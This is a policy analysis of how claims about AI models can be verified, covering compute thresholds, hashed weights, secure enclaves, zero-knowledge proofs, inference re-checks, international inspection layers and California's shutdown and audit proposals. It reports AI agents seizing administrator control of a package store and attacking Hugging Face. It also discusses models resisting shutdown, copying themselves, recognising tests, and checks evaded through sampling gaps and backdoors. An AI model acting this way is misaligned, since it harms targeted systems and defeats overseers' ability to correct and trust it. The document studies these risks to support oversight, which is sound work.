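Developers also learn to get more from the same computing. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls fourfold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 6 × 10^24 in two years, which is below even the EU's threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, for example, V3 was comparable to GPT-4o, which had probably used more than ten times as much computing.

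### A first filter

Thresholds based on computing can be useful without measuring risk well. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls them imperfect but among the best options for identifying models that may need further scrutiny. A developer can estimate how much computing a model's training will use before it starts, but can test the finished model's abilities only after training and learn how many people use it only after release. A threshold also spares most small developers the cost of extensive safety tests.

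More efficient training does not defeat this argument, because the leading developers tend to use efficiency gains to train still larger models. The newest and most capable models are therefore likely to stay above a fixed threshold. The threshold becomes a problem later, as smaller models reach abilities that were once dangerous enough to justify it, and as it covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. Epoch AI projects over 200 models above 10^26 by the start of 2030. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a response to the draft California Report, makes a similar point about thresholds becoming obsolete.

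Bommasani and colleagues conclude that computing should not be the only criterion for whether a rule applies, and that it may work best as an initial filter that is easy to apply. They see promise in thresholds based on dangerous abilities or actual impact, but nobody has settled which tests to trust, and developers of open models may not know how many people use their models. They also warn against letting companies alone decide whether a rule covers them. An earlier AI rule in New York left that decision to companies, and widespread "null compliance" followed, in which outsiders could not tell whether a company was exempt or ignoring the rule.

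SB 53 follows only part of this advice. Besides computing, its second criterion is the company's revenue, which has little to do with how dangerous a model is. Bommasani and colleagues had cautioned against relying on general measures of company size, and gave DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with an influential model. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that DeepSeek's models fell below California's compute threshold in 2025, although American government tests had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

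The EU's law is more flexible because the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations. The Commission takes into account the model's test results, its size and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. Outsiders can check some of those facts without knowing anything about the developer's chips.

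## Can cryptography and secure hardware prove a claim without exposing the model?

Training records can show how much computing a model took, but not whether the model that passed a safety test is the one answering customers. A developer might test one version and then release another that it has fine-tuned further or compressed to save money, and customers would probably not notice. The two versions can also differ by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies serving Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, scored only 61 to 72 percent on a rough measure of how closely the model's use of tools matched that of a reference version. Anthropic took weeks to notice a bug in its service that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

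An outsider with both sets of weights could compare them directly, but developers have good reasons not to hand them over. Cryptography and secure chips offer several ways to compare the weights while keeping them secret.

### Committing to a model

Most of these methods start with a cryptographic commitment, which works as follows:

1. The developer runs the file of weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters.
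2. It publishes the string.
3. Later, an auditor or a trusted program runs the same function on the weights in use.
4. If the two strings match, the files are identical. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files that share one.

The commitment reveals practically nothing about the weights, so the developer can safely publish it. But it doesn't show how the model behaves, and the developer needs a new one after every update, however small. The developer can also still change the filters, instructions and tools around the weights, unless it commits to those too. And someone still has to determine which weights the server is running.

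### One audit from start to finish

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a secure enclave, or "trusted execution environment", to prove claims about a model without exposing it. The computer's owner cannot read or alter the enclave's contents. A developer could use this method to prove its model's score on a secret set of dangerous questions.

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the questions and the program that will run the test.
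2. The enclave starts from a public program and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement of which program is running, using a secret key that the manufacturer controls.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then sends the weights, and the auditor sends the test, in a form that only this enclave can decrypt.
4. The enclave hashes the weights and the test, runs the test and produces one overall score. The chip signs a statement tying the score to both hashes, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
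5. When a customer uses the model, another enclave hashes the weights that the developer has loaded, and stops if they do not match the log. The customer receives a signed statement with each answer, linking it to the question, the model and the score.

The developer never sees the questions, so it cannot train the model on them, and the auditor never sees the weights.

Schnabl and colleagues demonstrated the method on an 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1, using three standard tests. Amazon's enclaves ran on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip. At the enclave's speed, a million-token attempt at one FrontierMath problem would take about six days. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the graphics chip $0.12, a 48-fold difference. The paper reports a 21.7-fold difference, but that is between the graphics chip and an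 ordinary processor without an enclave.

To fit the model into the enclave, the researchers compressed each weight to 4 bits. The compressed model scored 51.4 percent on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed model. The protocol allows a developer to audit the compressed model and serve the full one, if an enclave has confirmed that the compressed model was made from the full one. But customers would then be using a different model from the one that was scored, which is the problem the audit was meant to solve.

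Newer chips make this compromise less necessary. Nvidia has built enclaves into its recent AI chips, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a 4 to 8 percent loss of speed on the H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested models with up to 397 billion weights on a server with eight B200 chips. Well-configured enclaves slowed the models' answers by about 1 to 3 percent, but with standard software the slowdown could be 30 to 40 percent. Training on all eight chips was 10 to 13 percent slower.

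Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which benefits from low figures, but independent results for the H100 make theirs believable. They did not test whether the enclaves were secure or measure the overhead of producing and checking the signed statements. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that such checks added no overhead to running an 8-billion-weight model on Nvidia's H200.

Anyone who relies on these audits has to trust the chip's maker and the enclave's design. Cloud customers use enclaves to keep secrets from the company that owns the machine. In a safety audit, the developer may own the machine, so the party with the best physical access to it may also have a motive to cheat. Researchers have found several kinds of weakness in enclaves, so the signed statement identifies the software version to let users reject one with a known flaw.

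Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from different makers. This would make a false score harder to produce, but a single compromised enclave could then leak the weights. Their protocol also does not stop someone from blocking the connection, so a developer that controlled the machine might be able to keep a bad score out of the log.

### Proof without a trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince others that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The developer writes the model's calculation as a very large set of equations and commits to the weights and all the intermediate results. It then answers random challenges that it would almost certainly fail if any of the equations were false.

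Much of a model's work is adding up products. The "sumcheck" method reduces a claim about a sum of roughly a billion terms to 30 short rounds. In each round, the checker sends a random number, and the developer's reply halves the remaining problem. A developer that started with a false total could pass only by getting lucky in one of these rounds, and the odds of that are negligible.

Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, so people with little computing could check the claims of a very large developer. Producing the proof takes far more computing, which the developer has to supply. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that the zkLLM system needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. Proving one step of fine-tuning took two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about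 a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proofs are slow to produce because they use a kind of whole-number arithmetic that AI chips are poorly suited to, and because they have to account for every intermediate value. One fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model needed 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, although the system could work through it one layer at a time.

Estimates of how long it takes to prove a whole answer vary widely. Karvonen and colleagues repeat a figure of 18 days for 2,000 tokens, which assumes a new proof for every token. Newer systems prove the whole answer at once. One handles 174 tokens a minute, but for GPT-2, which has only 124 million weights. The company Attestable claims 53 tokens a second on one chip for Gemma 4 31B, Google's 31-billion-weight model. That would be about 20 times faster per token than zkLLM, on a model more than twice the size. The claim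 comes from the company's blog and has not been peer reviewed, so 13 billion weights is a safer figure for the largest model demonstrated so far.

A developer can also prove a narrower claim at lower cost. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets a developer prove that a committed model performs as well as the developer says on text that an auditor picks. For models with up to 13 billion weights, the parts of the calculation that the method covers took 16 to 131 seconds per 512 tokens, regardless of how long the original training took. The proof does not show what data the model was trained on.

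Another shortcut is to prove only a random sample of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to a pass of Llama-2-7B takes 5.8 milliseconds and each sampled item takes a tiny fraction of that, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove the same model's work. But the proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and it includes some of the model's weights and internal activity, which a developer might not want to keep revealing with every proof.

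### Running part of the work again

A checker can also repeat a calculation and compare the results. This is difficult because the same model can answer the same question differently. When researchers ran one prompt through Qwen-3-235B 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, they got 80 different answers. Chips add numbers in a different order depending on their workload, which changes the rounding and occasionally the next word.

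With DiFR, the provider and the checker agree on the number that determines the model's random choices. The checker then feeds the question and the finished answer into a trusted copy of the model and sees whether it would have picked the same tokens. With an honest provider, more than 98 percent match. The method can detect that a provider has compressed the model to 4 bits almost without error within 300 tokens, without adding to the provider's work. On the largest model they tested, which had 30 billion weights, Karvonen and colleagues found it hard to distinguish a small change in the randomness setting from ordinary differences between types of chip.

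The checker needs the weights, so checking a closed model would require an enclave or a secure room at the developer. Anyone with suitable chips can already check companies that serve open models, using code that Karvonen and colleagues have published.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, apply the same idea to customers who pay a developer to fine-tune a closed model. They divide the training into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few steps. The developer saves the state at the edges of every block and sends the customer hashes of those states. After training ends, the customer picks blocks at random, and an enclave runs them again. The developer has to commit to the hashes before it knows which blocks the customer will pick, so it cannot run only those blocks honestly.

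Keeping these records slowed training by 11 to 28 percent for a 14-billion-weight model and by 18 to 36 percent for one with 8 billion. The customer's chance of catching a cheat is approximately:

chance = 1 − (1 − s)^k

Here, s is the share of blocks the customer checks and k is the number of blocks the cheating affects. If a developer skips half of the training steps, checking 5 percent of the blocks catches the cheating 99.3 percent of the time. But a developer that alters a tenth of the weights at one step may affect only one block, and a customer who checked half the blocks would have a 50 percent chance of finding it. Sampling therefore works well against a developer that skips work throughout training but can easily miss a single deliberate change, such as a backdoor. The customer can be sure of catching such a change only by checking every block, which means repeating all the training.

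Normal rounding differences can also hide some kinds of tampering. Jin and colleagues found this when they checked a model's answers at 16-bit precision, and they recommend at least 32 bits. Asad and Grunseid ran all their models at 16 bits or fewer, so following this advice could make a commercial service much more expensive.

| Method | What it proves | What the checker must trust | Measured cost | Largest model shown |
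|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Two files of weights are identical | The hash function; that the developer committed to everything relevant | One pass over the file | No practical limit |
| Test in an enclave | The committed model got this score on this test | The chip's maker; the enclave; the test program | Prototype: 48 times a graphics chip. Newer chips: 1–3% slower | Full audit: 8 billion weights. Running in an enclave: 397 billion |
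| Zero-knowledge proof of a model's output | The committed model produced this output | The cryptography; that the equations describe the model | About 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens | 13 billion; a company claims 31 billion |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning | A training step followed the declared method on the committed data | The same | About 1,000 times the step itself | 13 billion |
| Re-running answers | The provider very probably used the stated model and settings | The checker's copy of the model | None for the provider | 30 billion |
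| Re-running blocks of training | The sampled blocks followed the agreed method | The enclave; the starting model | 11–36% slower training | 14 billion |

### What a perfect proof leaves open

Even if all these methods worked perfectly on the largest models, they would prove only that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, not that the test measures safety. A developer could prove that its model had failed a test of hacking skill when the model had failed only because it ran out of tokens or did so on purpose. The signature might even make matters worse by making a poor test seem more trustworthy.

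In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) acknowledge a similar problem with rules. Even if inspectors confirmed that every model scored below an agreed limit, somebody would still have to show that the limit reduced the danger.

Secure hardware could nevertheless improve the tests. An enclave can run any program that both sides accept, including one that examines a model's internal activity. This would make it harder for developers to object that a white-box test would expose the weights. Seth and Sankarapu's proposal for more white-box evidence builds on research into such arrangements.

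### Agreements between rival states

Verification is hardest between states that distrust each other. China has little reason to accept a signature from an American chip, and either government might be willing to attack the other's equipment. Baker and colleagues consider how such states could check compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, such as a ban on widely releasing a powerful model before testing it.

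Inspectors would have to confirm that each state's declared models and outputs came from the work it reported, and that the models met the agreed standard. They would also have to rule out undeclared work, both in known data centres and in hidden ones. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips keep records of what they run, for confidential analysis | States may not trust the supplier; some chips may need replacing |
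| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Engineers still have to solve technical and security problems |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Inspectors re-run some declared work and check that the total accounts for the chips' activity | It probably needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
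| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions between staff | People may lie successfully |
| Intelligence agencies | States use spies and intercepted communications | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

In principle, each layer could verify compliance alone, and a state that evaded one would still face the others. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent". That seems overstated for the taps and sensors, which may both rely on small computing clusters that the two sides have to secure together. A flaw in those clusters could defeat both. The three layers that rely on people need little new technology. States will probably be able to evade the other three until research makes substantial progress.

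Cankaya's more recent *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a design that doesn't need a chip both sides trust. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics for inspecting nuclear weapons, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. In Cankaya's design, taps on a data centre's cables hash the traffic going in and out. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the inspected state keeps the traffic. When the inspectors pick a hash at random, the state has to produce the matching data in a sealed room inside the data centre. Three computers there, one for each side and one for a third party, re-run the work, and a verdict leaves the room only if their results match.

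The inspectors can check a small sample of the records. If 3,000 random checks find no problem, they can be 95 percent confident that less than 0.1 percent of the records are false, whatever the size of the data centre. However, in a data centre with 100,000 chips, 0.1 percent of the work is still equal to the work of 100 chips.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed room. At zkLLM's speed, one A100 would take about 28 days to produce 3,000 proofs for a 13-billion-parameter model, so 28 A100s could produce them in about a day. But standard systems reveal the model's architecture, which a state may want to keep secret.

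Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents the design as a working draft and asks experts to find its faults. Training a model would be harder to monitor than using it to answer questions, because the chips exchange far more data during training. A software bug could also cause a failed check, so a cheating state could blame a malfunction and an honest one might be falsely accused. The draft leaves the two sides to agree on a procedure for telling bugs from cheating.

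Sampling does not help with a data centre that inspectors don't know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which describes the kind of tap Cankaya needs, does not cover hidden computing. One way to look for it is to track the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses timing a chip's replies to trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means that the chip is near the server. The paper suggests that governments could use export controls to test such methods before an AI agreement depends on them.

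Another option is to limit what known chips can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests connecting them with slow cables, so that they could still run trained models but large-scale training would be effectively impossible. This assumes the training methods of 2025, and would be less effective against a method that needed less communication between chips.

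The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* is more cautious about hardware. The board thinks that inspectors can verify the amount, use and location of computing now or in the near future. It says enclaves already allow some checks but are probably not secure against every state. The experts it cites disagree about whether states could rely on verification hardware. Their predictions range from production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Baker and Miles Brundage, who both co-wrote the six-layer paper, took part in the board's expert discussion, so the two documents are not fully independent.

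### What is ready

Amodo says that in July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. The company is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It wants governments and developers to say which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one. Such a claim might be that a data centre is answering questions and not training, or that it is serving a model that has passed certain tests.

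Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the verification methods there and publishes the results, including failures. Its findings should be more informative than the companies' own forecasts, since both companies benefit if governments adopt the technology. But the site has only a few racks, and an agreement between states would have to cover thousands of chips.

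## Should governments do less than verify, or more?

Checking a claim does little good unless somebody can act on the result. The Trump administration is content with companies' voluntary promises. California's outgoing governor wants the state to set safety standards and be able to shut down a dangerous model. Others want the federal government to approve every frontier model before the public can use it.

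### Promises without a law

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking any law.

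Voluntary arrangements can start quickly. On 12 September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators employee-like access, and by 15 October Anthropic had begun giving it to METR. Illinois's compulsory audits don't start until 2028, about 18 months after the governor signed the law. California's new rules for auditors are also slow, although Governor Newsom has ordered his agencies to bring some deadlines forward by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

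Trump's other arguments concern cost and competition. In an order he signed in December 2025, he said excessive state regulation was stifling the AI industry and told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026). Republicans in Congress had already proposed a ten-year ban on such laws because they feared a patchwork of rules would make the country less competitive, TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* reports.

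The California Report answered that a state could protect its citizens while aligning its standards with those of other states (quoted in Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*). So far, this has largely happened. California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds for computing and revenue, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the usual deadline in all three. Audits could cause more trouble, because if two states approved different auditors to check against different standards, a developer would have to pay twice for much the same work. That risk is a reason for Congress to pass a single national law, which could prevent the duplication, but it doesn't justify having no rule.

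The White House also argues that slowing down would give China an advantage. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that businesses are already exploring open-weight models, mostly from China. Restrictions on American developers would not slow those models. But an outside test delays a release only if it ends after the company is otherwise ready, and evaluators can do much of their work during development. Nguyen also thinks buyers want assurance that a model is safe and controllable, so American companies that can provide it would have an advantage. The argument about China is much stronger against limits on research than against checking claims.

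Safety testing of electrical goods offers some support for the voluntary approach. American manufacturers have used a private tester, Underwriters Laboratories, for more than a century, often because insurers and retailers wanted certified products. The arrangement worked because insurers and retailers could lose money on a dangerous product and could refuse to deal with its maker. An AI developer's business customers have similar power, but the owner of a website that an escaped agent attacks may never have dealt with the developer. Cigarette makers' voluntary statements about health show that self-policing can fail badly in that situation.

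The accord's supporters also have to explain what happens when a company finds its promise inconvenient. In Mowshowitz's judgement, OpenAI's agreements with assessors in November fell short of what Altman had promised in September, and nobody could make the company do more. The government's voluntary process for testing cyber risks is also hard to judge, because the White House has refused to disclose much about it. Voluntary access has produced valuable evidence, but it is least dependable when the evidence would embarrass the company.

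### California asks for the power to act

Newsom commissioned new recommendations on 18 September, nine days after signing the state's two laws on auditors. Some of the measures he asked his agencies to consider, including a "kill switch", had been in SB 1047, which he vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Government Operations Agency consulted the state's emergency office and four outside experts for the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom released on 18 November.

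The table compares the main proposals with SB 53. The details come from the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, and Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and supports the plan.

| Subject | SB 53 | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Each company writes its own framework | The state sets minimum standards for safety, security and transparency |
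| Outside checks | The company describes any that it uses | State-licensed organisations test throughout training, development and deployment, and give the state their unredacted findings |
| Incidents | 15 days to report a narrow set of events | 48 hours for most reports, which would include any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt |
| Shutdown | No state power to order one | Companies must have a tested shutdown plan; the state can order a shutdown in an emergency |
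| AI doing AI research | Confidential summaries of the risks from internal use | Quarterly figures on the computing involved; the state can cap it |
| Whistleblowers | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Contractors and former employees as well |

The case for these powers is that a verifier who finds a serious problem under SB 53 may be unable to stop it. The attorney general can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but a company can easily comply with a weak one. Under the proposal, a company would have to prove that it met the state's standards. According to Wiblin, a court could bar the company from further model development until it did.

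The Hugging Face attack is a useful test of the plan. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal package store. If that counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to tell the state by 7 July. It resumed testing that day, and the attack came four days later. Officials could have asked for proof that the problem was fixed, but they might still have accepted OpenAI's assurance, since its staff thought they had repaired the store.

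The shutdown power would probably have come too late, because OpenAI did not learn that the agents were its own until a week after the attack had ended. A state cannot order a company to stop an attack that neither has noticed, so the power to act depends on monitoring that works.

An emergency order would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the danger and lift it once the danger had passed. The emergency office would then investigate. These limits are sensible because a shutdown could disrupt hospitals and businesses that rely on the model.

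A shutdown may also fail. The California proposals would require companies to test whether a model could resist being turned off or copy itself to other servers, and independent evaluators would check the companies' plans. But the proposals acknowledge that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Once a developer has published a model's weights, turning off its own copy does not affect anyone else's.

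### A limit on AI research by AI

The most unusual proposal would let California cap the share of computing that a company gives to AI systems doing AI research. The aim is to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little or no human help. Supporters fear that this would speed up progress so much that people could no longer check the results.

This would be one of the hardest rules to verify. Cloud bills and electricity meters cannot show whether an agent is designing a new training method or fixing a customer's software. Inspectors would need the company's job records and a definition of AI research that the company could not evade by relabelling its work. They would also have to decide how to count an engineer who sets a goal in the morning and lets agents run experiments all day.

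A cap on the share of computing would also affect companies unequally. With a cap of 20 percent, a company with 500,000 chips could use 100,000 for automated research, while one with 50,000 could use only 10,000. Either could do more research under the cap by buying more chips or using its existing ones more efficiently. A cap on the total amount of computing would set the same limit for every company, however many chips it had, but officials would have to keep revising it as methods improved.

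The risk that AI research will advance faster than people can check it is a good reason to require the quarterly figures now. The evidence for any particular cap is much weaker. Even METR, which is well placed to judge the speed of progress, could only give a wide range for Anthropic's recent acceleration.

### Where California's proposals stand

None of these recommendations is binding. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office in January. In a statement reproduced in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Becerra promises to work quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reports and shutdown authority, but he does not mention the cap on AI research.

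The legislature would also have to decide who pays the evaluators and who chooses them. The report suggests that legislators consider letting state officials assign evaluators to companies, which would remove one of the main threats to the evaluators' independence. The report also recommends funding CalCompute, the public cluster that still has no money, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors.

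The surcharge would probably raise little. If five developers each paid $5 million a year for audits and the surcharge were 10 percent, CalCompute would receive $2.5 million. At $2 per chip-hour, that would keep about 140 chips running all year, enough to hold only a few copies of a very large model. The surcharge would also add more to the price of a thorough audit than a superficial one, which would give developers a reason to choose the superficial one. A levy on the developers' own computing would raise more without making audits more expensive.

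Whether the plan matters may depend on how soon it takes effect. According to Wiblin, a law that California passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but would need two-thirds of the votes in both houses. A bill passed in a special session would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats, but the L.A. Times opinion column *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* predicts that the industry will fight many of the reforms, as it did when it weakened SB 53.

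Companies could also sue. Wiblin expects them to argue that disclosure rules violate free speech, that California is regulating conduct beyond its borders, or that the shutdown power denies them due process. Overriding the state's rules with federal law would take an act of Congress. A strong federal law is also unlikely soon. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, as Wiblin notes in a separate episode on Congress. Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, so they would need up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

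### Permission before release

A government could avoid some emergencies by refusing to allow the release of dangerous models. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the United States should require a review of every frontier model before release and block any that fails. The law would define frontier models by how much training they had and what they could do. Reviews would continue after release, and defenders of critical infrastructure could get a new model before everyone else.

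Sexton considers two ways to do this. CAISI, the federal testing centre, could make the decision itself. It could use classified evidence more easily than a private auditor, but it would need at least $100 million a year, and its current budget is $15 million. METR alone has raised commitments worth almost five times that. The alternative is to license private verification organisations. They might be faster and less exposed to political pressure, but they would depend on the developers for income.

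The FRONTIER Act, the bill before Congress that would use such organisations, does not go this far. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the bill would not require anyone to decide before each release whether the public should get the model.

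He compares AI with medicines, nuclear energy and cars, which he says the government vets before they reach the public. Cars are a poor example, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles. The regulator tests some of them after they go on sale and can order a recall. This system is closer to "trust but verify" with enforcement powers, and suggests that a government can regulate a dangerous product without approving each new version.

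Medicines support Sexton's argument better, because a manufacturer has to produce evidence from trials before it can sell a drug. But Sexton admits that the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act, and cites a sunscreen ingredient that it approved in June 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. A drug also stays the same after approval, while a developer may change its model every few weeks, so the reviewer would have to decide which changes needed a new review.

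Testing models before release would also miss harm they cause while still inside the company, such as the Hugging Face attack. California's proposal would address that danger more directly because it covers training and internal use.

The science is a further obstacle, because evaluators can rarely show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. That makes it hard to answer the question Sexton wants them to answer, "Is this model safe to release?" A law could more realistically list specific dangers and require tests for each, with a computing budget large enough that failing to find a dangerous ability would be meaningful. The decision to release would still be a judgement about the remaining risk, as Sexton acknowledges.

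### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Even without a vetting law, the US government has already halted access to a model. According to Sexton, it issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had discovered a jailbreak and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or saying what had changed to make the model safe.

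Sexton cites a statement Anthropic issued the same day. Its title refers to a directive to suspend access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which supports the outline of his account. He relies on a Wall Street Journal article for the origin of the decision. According to its headline, talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials triggered the crackdown. The government's reasons remain unclear, and Sexton uses the episode to argue for a different system.

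He asks whether officials would have treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same way, and suggests that the administration may have been predisposed to punish Anthropic after a dispute with the Department of War. The suspicion is reasonable, but he gives no direct evidence of the motive. To support his claim that the two models had similar abilities, he cites an article comparing them as coding agents, which is little evidence of how easily someone could misuse either one. A fair comparison would test both models with the same jailbreaks and dangerous tasks.

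The episode can support opposite conclusions. Sexton thinks the government already has a veto over releases, so a law would make its use more predictable. Someone who distrusts the administration could reply that compulsory review would give it many more chances to favour some companies. Both concerns are justified, and the outcome would depend on how much discretion the law gave officials.

A law could reduce that freedom by fixing the tests and the failing scores in advance, applying them to every company, and requiring a public explanation and a decision by a set date. It could also give developers a quick appeal to a court. Under such rules, a jailbreak alone would not be enough to suspend a model, because testers find jailbreaks in many models. Officials would have to show that the jailbreak gave people access to a specified danger. These rules would make partisan decisions easier to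 expose, though a president could still appoint partisan reviewers or pressure them in private.

### When a pass makes people careless

Verification might do harm if people put too much faith in a passed check. Suppose that 10 of 100 models have a serious hidden danger, and a check catches six of them without failing any safe model. Four of the 94 models that pass are still dangerous, so the risk for each passed model is about 4 percent, down from 10 percent before the check. But if people then relied on passed models more than two and a half times as heavily as before, and harm rose in proportion, those four models would do more damage than the original ten would have.

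In 2015, for example, it emerged that Volkswagen had fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise an official emissions test and reduce pollution during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Regulators and customers had trusted the test results for years. An AI model might do something similar without being programmed to, because models increasingly recognise tests.

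The same case also shows the value of checking. The original test was misleading, but independent researchers whom the company had not chosen found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Regulators then had the power to investigate and punish the company. For AI, this supports testing after release and investigating incidents, and it weakens the case for relying on a single approval.

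General-purpose models make false confidence more likely, because no auditor can test every use. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote AB 1405, points out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess add to the problem. An evaluator can limit the damage by stating exactly which version it tested, with what access and computing budget, and when the result should expire. Regulators would have to require the same precision from companies, which will be tempted to shorten a careful conclusion to "independently verified".

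### Who can afford to be checked

The final objection is that compulsory checks protect large companies from competition. An audit costs roughly the same however many customers a developer has, and large companies already have lawyers and safety staff to handle it. Critics of SB 1047 feared it would stifle innovation and harm developers of open models.

Financial regulation gives this objection some support. After Enron collapsed, Congress required outside auditors to examine public companies' internal financial controls. The expense fell more heavily on small companies, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted those with less than $75 million in publicly traded shares. It kept the requirement for larger companies, whose failure could hurt many more investors.

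SB 53's computing threshold already exempts most start-ups. Companies that reach it can afford an audit, because training a model at that threshold would cost about $140 million and even a $5 million audit would add less than 4 percent.

California's $500 million revenue threshold needlessly protects some companies. A developer with wealthy investors and few customers could train a very dangerous model while staying below it. The November recommendations would treat a company as a large developer if it invested enough in AI research, whatever its revenue. AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage leads, supports the change. The change would place the burden on companies according to what they can build, but lawmakers should keep the threshold high enough to spare university laboratories and firms that only adapt other people's models.

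Delay could hurt small developers more than fees do. Suppose a start-up spends $10 million a month and has one model to sell. During a two-month wait for approval, it would spend $20 million with no income, while OpenAI could keep selling its older models. The scarcity of evaluators would make this worse, because a large company could reserve their time in advance. A government that required approval before release would therefore need to guarantee a decision by a fixed date and pay for enough reviewers to meet it. Checks during development or after release would strain a small company's cash much less.
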